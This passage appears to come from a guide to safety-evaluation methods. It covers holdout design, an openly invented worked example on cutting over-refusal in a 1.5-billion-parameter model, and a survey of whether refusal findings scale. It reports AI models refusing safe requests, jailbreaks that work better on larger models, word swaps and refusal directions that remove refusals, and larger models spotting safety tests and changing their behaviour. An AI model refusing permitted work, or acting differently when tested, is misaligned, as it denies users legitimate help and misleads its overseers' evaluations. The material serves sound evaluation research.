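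A colleague who isn't involved in the training can write or select the test prompts and hold them back until the end. The tuning team needs a separate development set that contains no rewordings of the test requests. The final scores should come from a different judge from the one used in development. Public benchmarks are less suitable as the only test because the model's developer may have used them, as Microsoft did with XSTest.

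The team should publish the prompts afterwards so that other researchers can reproduce the result. It would then need new prompts for its next model.

### A worked example

Suppose a team knows that refusal training makes its 1.5-billion-parameter model reject too many safe requests. The team wants to know whether adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data would help. All the numbers in this example are invented.

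The team trains three versions of the same base model, each on 10,000 examples. The control gets only general examples. In the "refusals only" version, 1,500 refusals replace some of the general examples. The "refusals and look-alikes" version gets the same refusals plus 1,500 helpful answers to safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. All three run at 16-bit precision with the same chat template, no system prompt, a temperature of zero and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

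Before training, the team decides to count the look-alikes as a success if they lower the over-refusal rate and the refusal rate on harmful prompts falls by less than five points. It expects the two refusal-trained versions to disagree on about 15% of harmful prompts, which would require 470 pairs. A colleague writes 600 in case the versions disagree more often.

| Version | Prompts | Refused | Completed the task | Harmless failure | Incoherent |
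|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Harmful | 30 | 432 | 84 | 54 |
| Control | Safe | 6 | 480 | 72 | 42 |
| Refusals only | Harmful | 516 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Refusals only | Safe | 168 | 354 | 54 | 24 |
| Refusals and look-alikes | Harmful | 504 | 51 | 27 | 18 |
| Refusals and look-alikes | Safe | 54 | 456 | 60 | 30 |

The control refused only 5% of the harmful prompts, but 28% of its replies to them were harmless. Without the separate labels, the team might have thought the model already refused more than a quarter of harmful requests.

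Adding look-alikes cut over-refusal from 28% to 9%. The two versions disagreed on 138 safe prompts, of which the "refusals only" version refused 126 and the version with look-alikes refused 12. The 19-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval of 15.5 to 22.5 points.

On harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 86% to 84%. The two versions disagreed on 72 prompts, split 42 to 30, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. The loss is therefore probably below the five-point limit, although the interval ends close to it. On the same results, d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, rose from 1.66 to 2.34, so the look-alikes did more than make the model less willing to refuse.

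The team also repeats the comparison on the 480 pairs where the control completed the safe version. The refusal rates on the harmful versions are 87% and 85%, so the result doesn't depend on tasks that were too hard for the model.

Next, two people read 50 of the replies that the judge labelled as refusals from the version with look-alikes. They find two that apologised and then gave the harmful content. If that 4% error rate held for all 504 refusals, there would be about 20 more harmful completions, raising the rate from 8.5% to 12%. But with a sample of only 50, the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 68, so the team needs to read more of the refusals from both versions before it publishes the comparison.

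Finally, the team repeats the training with two other random seeds to check that over-refusal falls each time.

### Do the results carry over to larger models?

Researchers often study small models because they can't run the same experiments on large ones. They can modify a small model directly if its weights are open, and training it is cheap enough to repeat. Menezes and colleagues, for instance, could train six versions of Manacá to test one component of the safety data.

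Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used open weights to find where in a model refusals come from. They studied two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each pair had a model trained for safety and a less safe model with the same architecture. They copied selected weights from the safer model into the other and counted the resulting refusals.

Copying the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The researchers then searched for the most useful group of four feed-forward layers. The best group was layers 8 to 11 in all six searches, one for each combination of the two pairs and three sets of harmful prompts.

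This is good evidence that two model families can store refusals in similar places. But the main tests used only 30 prompts each, chosen because the safer model refused them and the other complied. The second pair may also differ in more than safety training, because its safer model came from Llama's instruct version. The models in both pairs are about the same size, so the study can't show that the pattern holds for much larger models.

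Some effects on behaviour do hold across a wider range of models. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), replacing words in harmful prompts that models had refused removed between 9% and 20% of the refusals in four Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and 23% in Llama 3.2 3B. The system prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study also shifted refusals in the same direction in all 13 models, although the three largest commercial systems received only 28 to 30 requests each.

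Other effects change direction with model size. The safety warning that made Qwen2.5-3B less safe made the 14-billion-parameter version slightly safer. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking mode increased risk in the 0.6- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models but reduced it in the medium-sized ones. Latif and colleagues found no such reduction at 4 or 8 billion parameters, so the reduction in medium-sized models seems to depend on the test.

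Weak comprehension is a particular problem at the smallest sizes. In the word-replacement study, a second judge rated 24% of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's original replies as harmful, compared with 0.1% for the 9-billion-parameter model. The first judge had counted these replies as refusals. The smaller model may have refused and then helped anyway, or its replies may have been harder to judge. Either way, a "refusal" from it is less likely to mean the same thing as one from a larger model.

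Testing on a small model can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In the test of 59 small models, larger models were more vulnerable to some elaborate jailbreaks, perhaps because they could follow the instructions. An attack's failure on a 1-billion-parameter model is therefore poor evidence that it would fail on a 70-billion-parameter one.

Larger models may over-refuse less. In *aiXamine* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B handled safe prompts better than the 1B version, and Qwen2.5-14B did better than Qwen2.5-7B. But developers often train different sizes differently, even within a family, and training probably differs even more between small open models and commercial systems. On one benchmark, Latif and colleagues found unsafe answers in 2.5% to 4.3% of cases for three commercial models and 10.8% to 21.8% for three small instruct models, though this comparison can't show how much of the difference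 comes from size.

Similar refusals may also have different causes inside the model. Earlier research summarised by Zong and colleagues found that adding or removing a single direction in a model's internal activity could turn refusals on or off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 such directions in Gemma 2 9B and found that they mainly tracked the reason the model gave for refusing. A method that works on one kind of refusal in a small model might therefore fail on another kind in a large one.

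Large models may detect that a prompt is part of a safety test and respond more cautiously as a result. Small models are probably less likely to detect this, which makes their responses easier to interpret. But an experiment on small models can't show how much detecting a test would change a larger model's responses.

The safest approach is to predict the direction of an effect rather than its size, and to test the prediction at several model sizes before making a general claim. In the invented study, the team could predict that look-alike prompts would also reduce over-refusal in an 8-billion-parameter model. It would have no good reason to expect a 19-point reduction, especially if the larger model initially refused only 10% of safe prompts.
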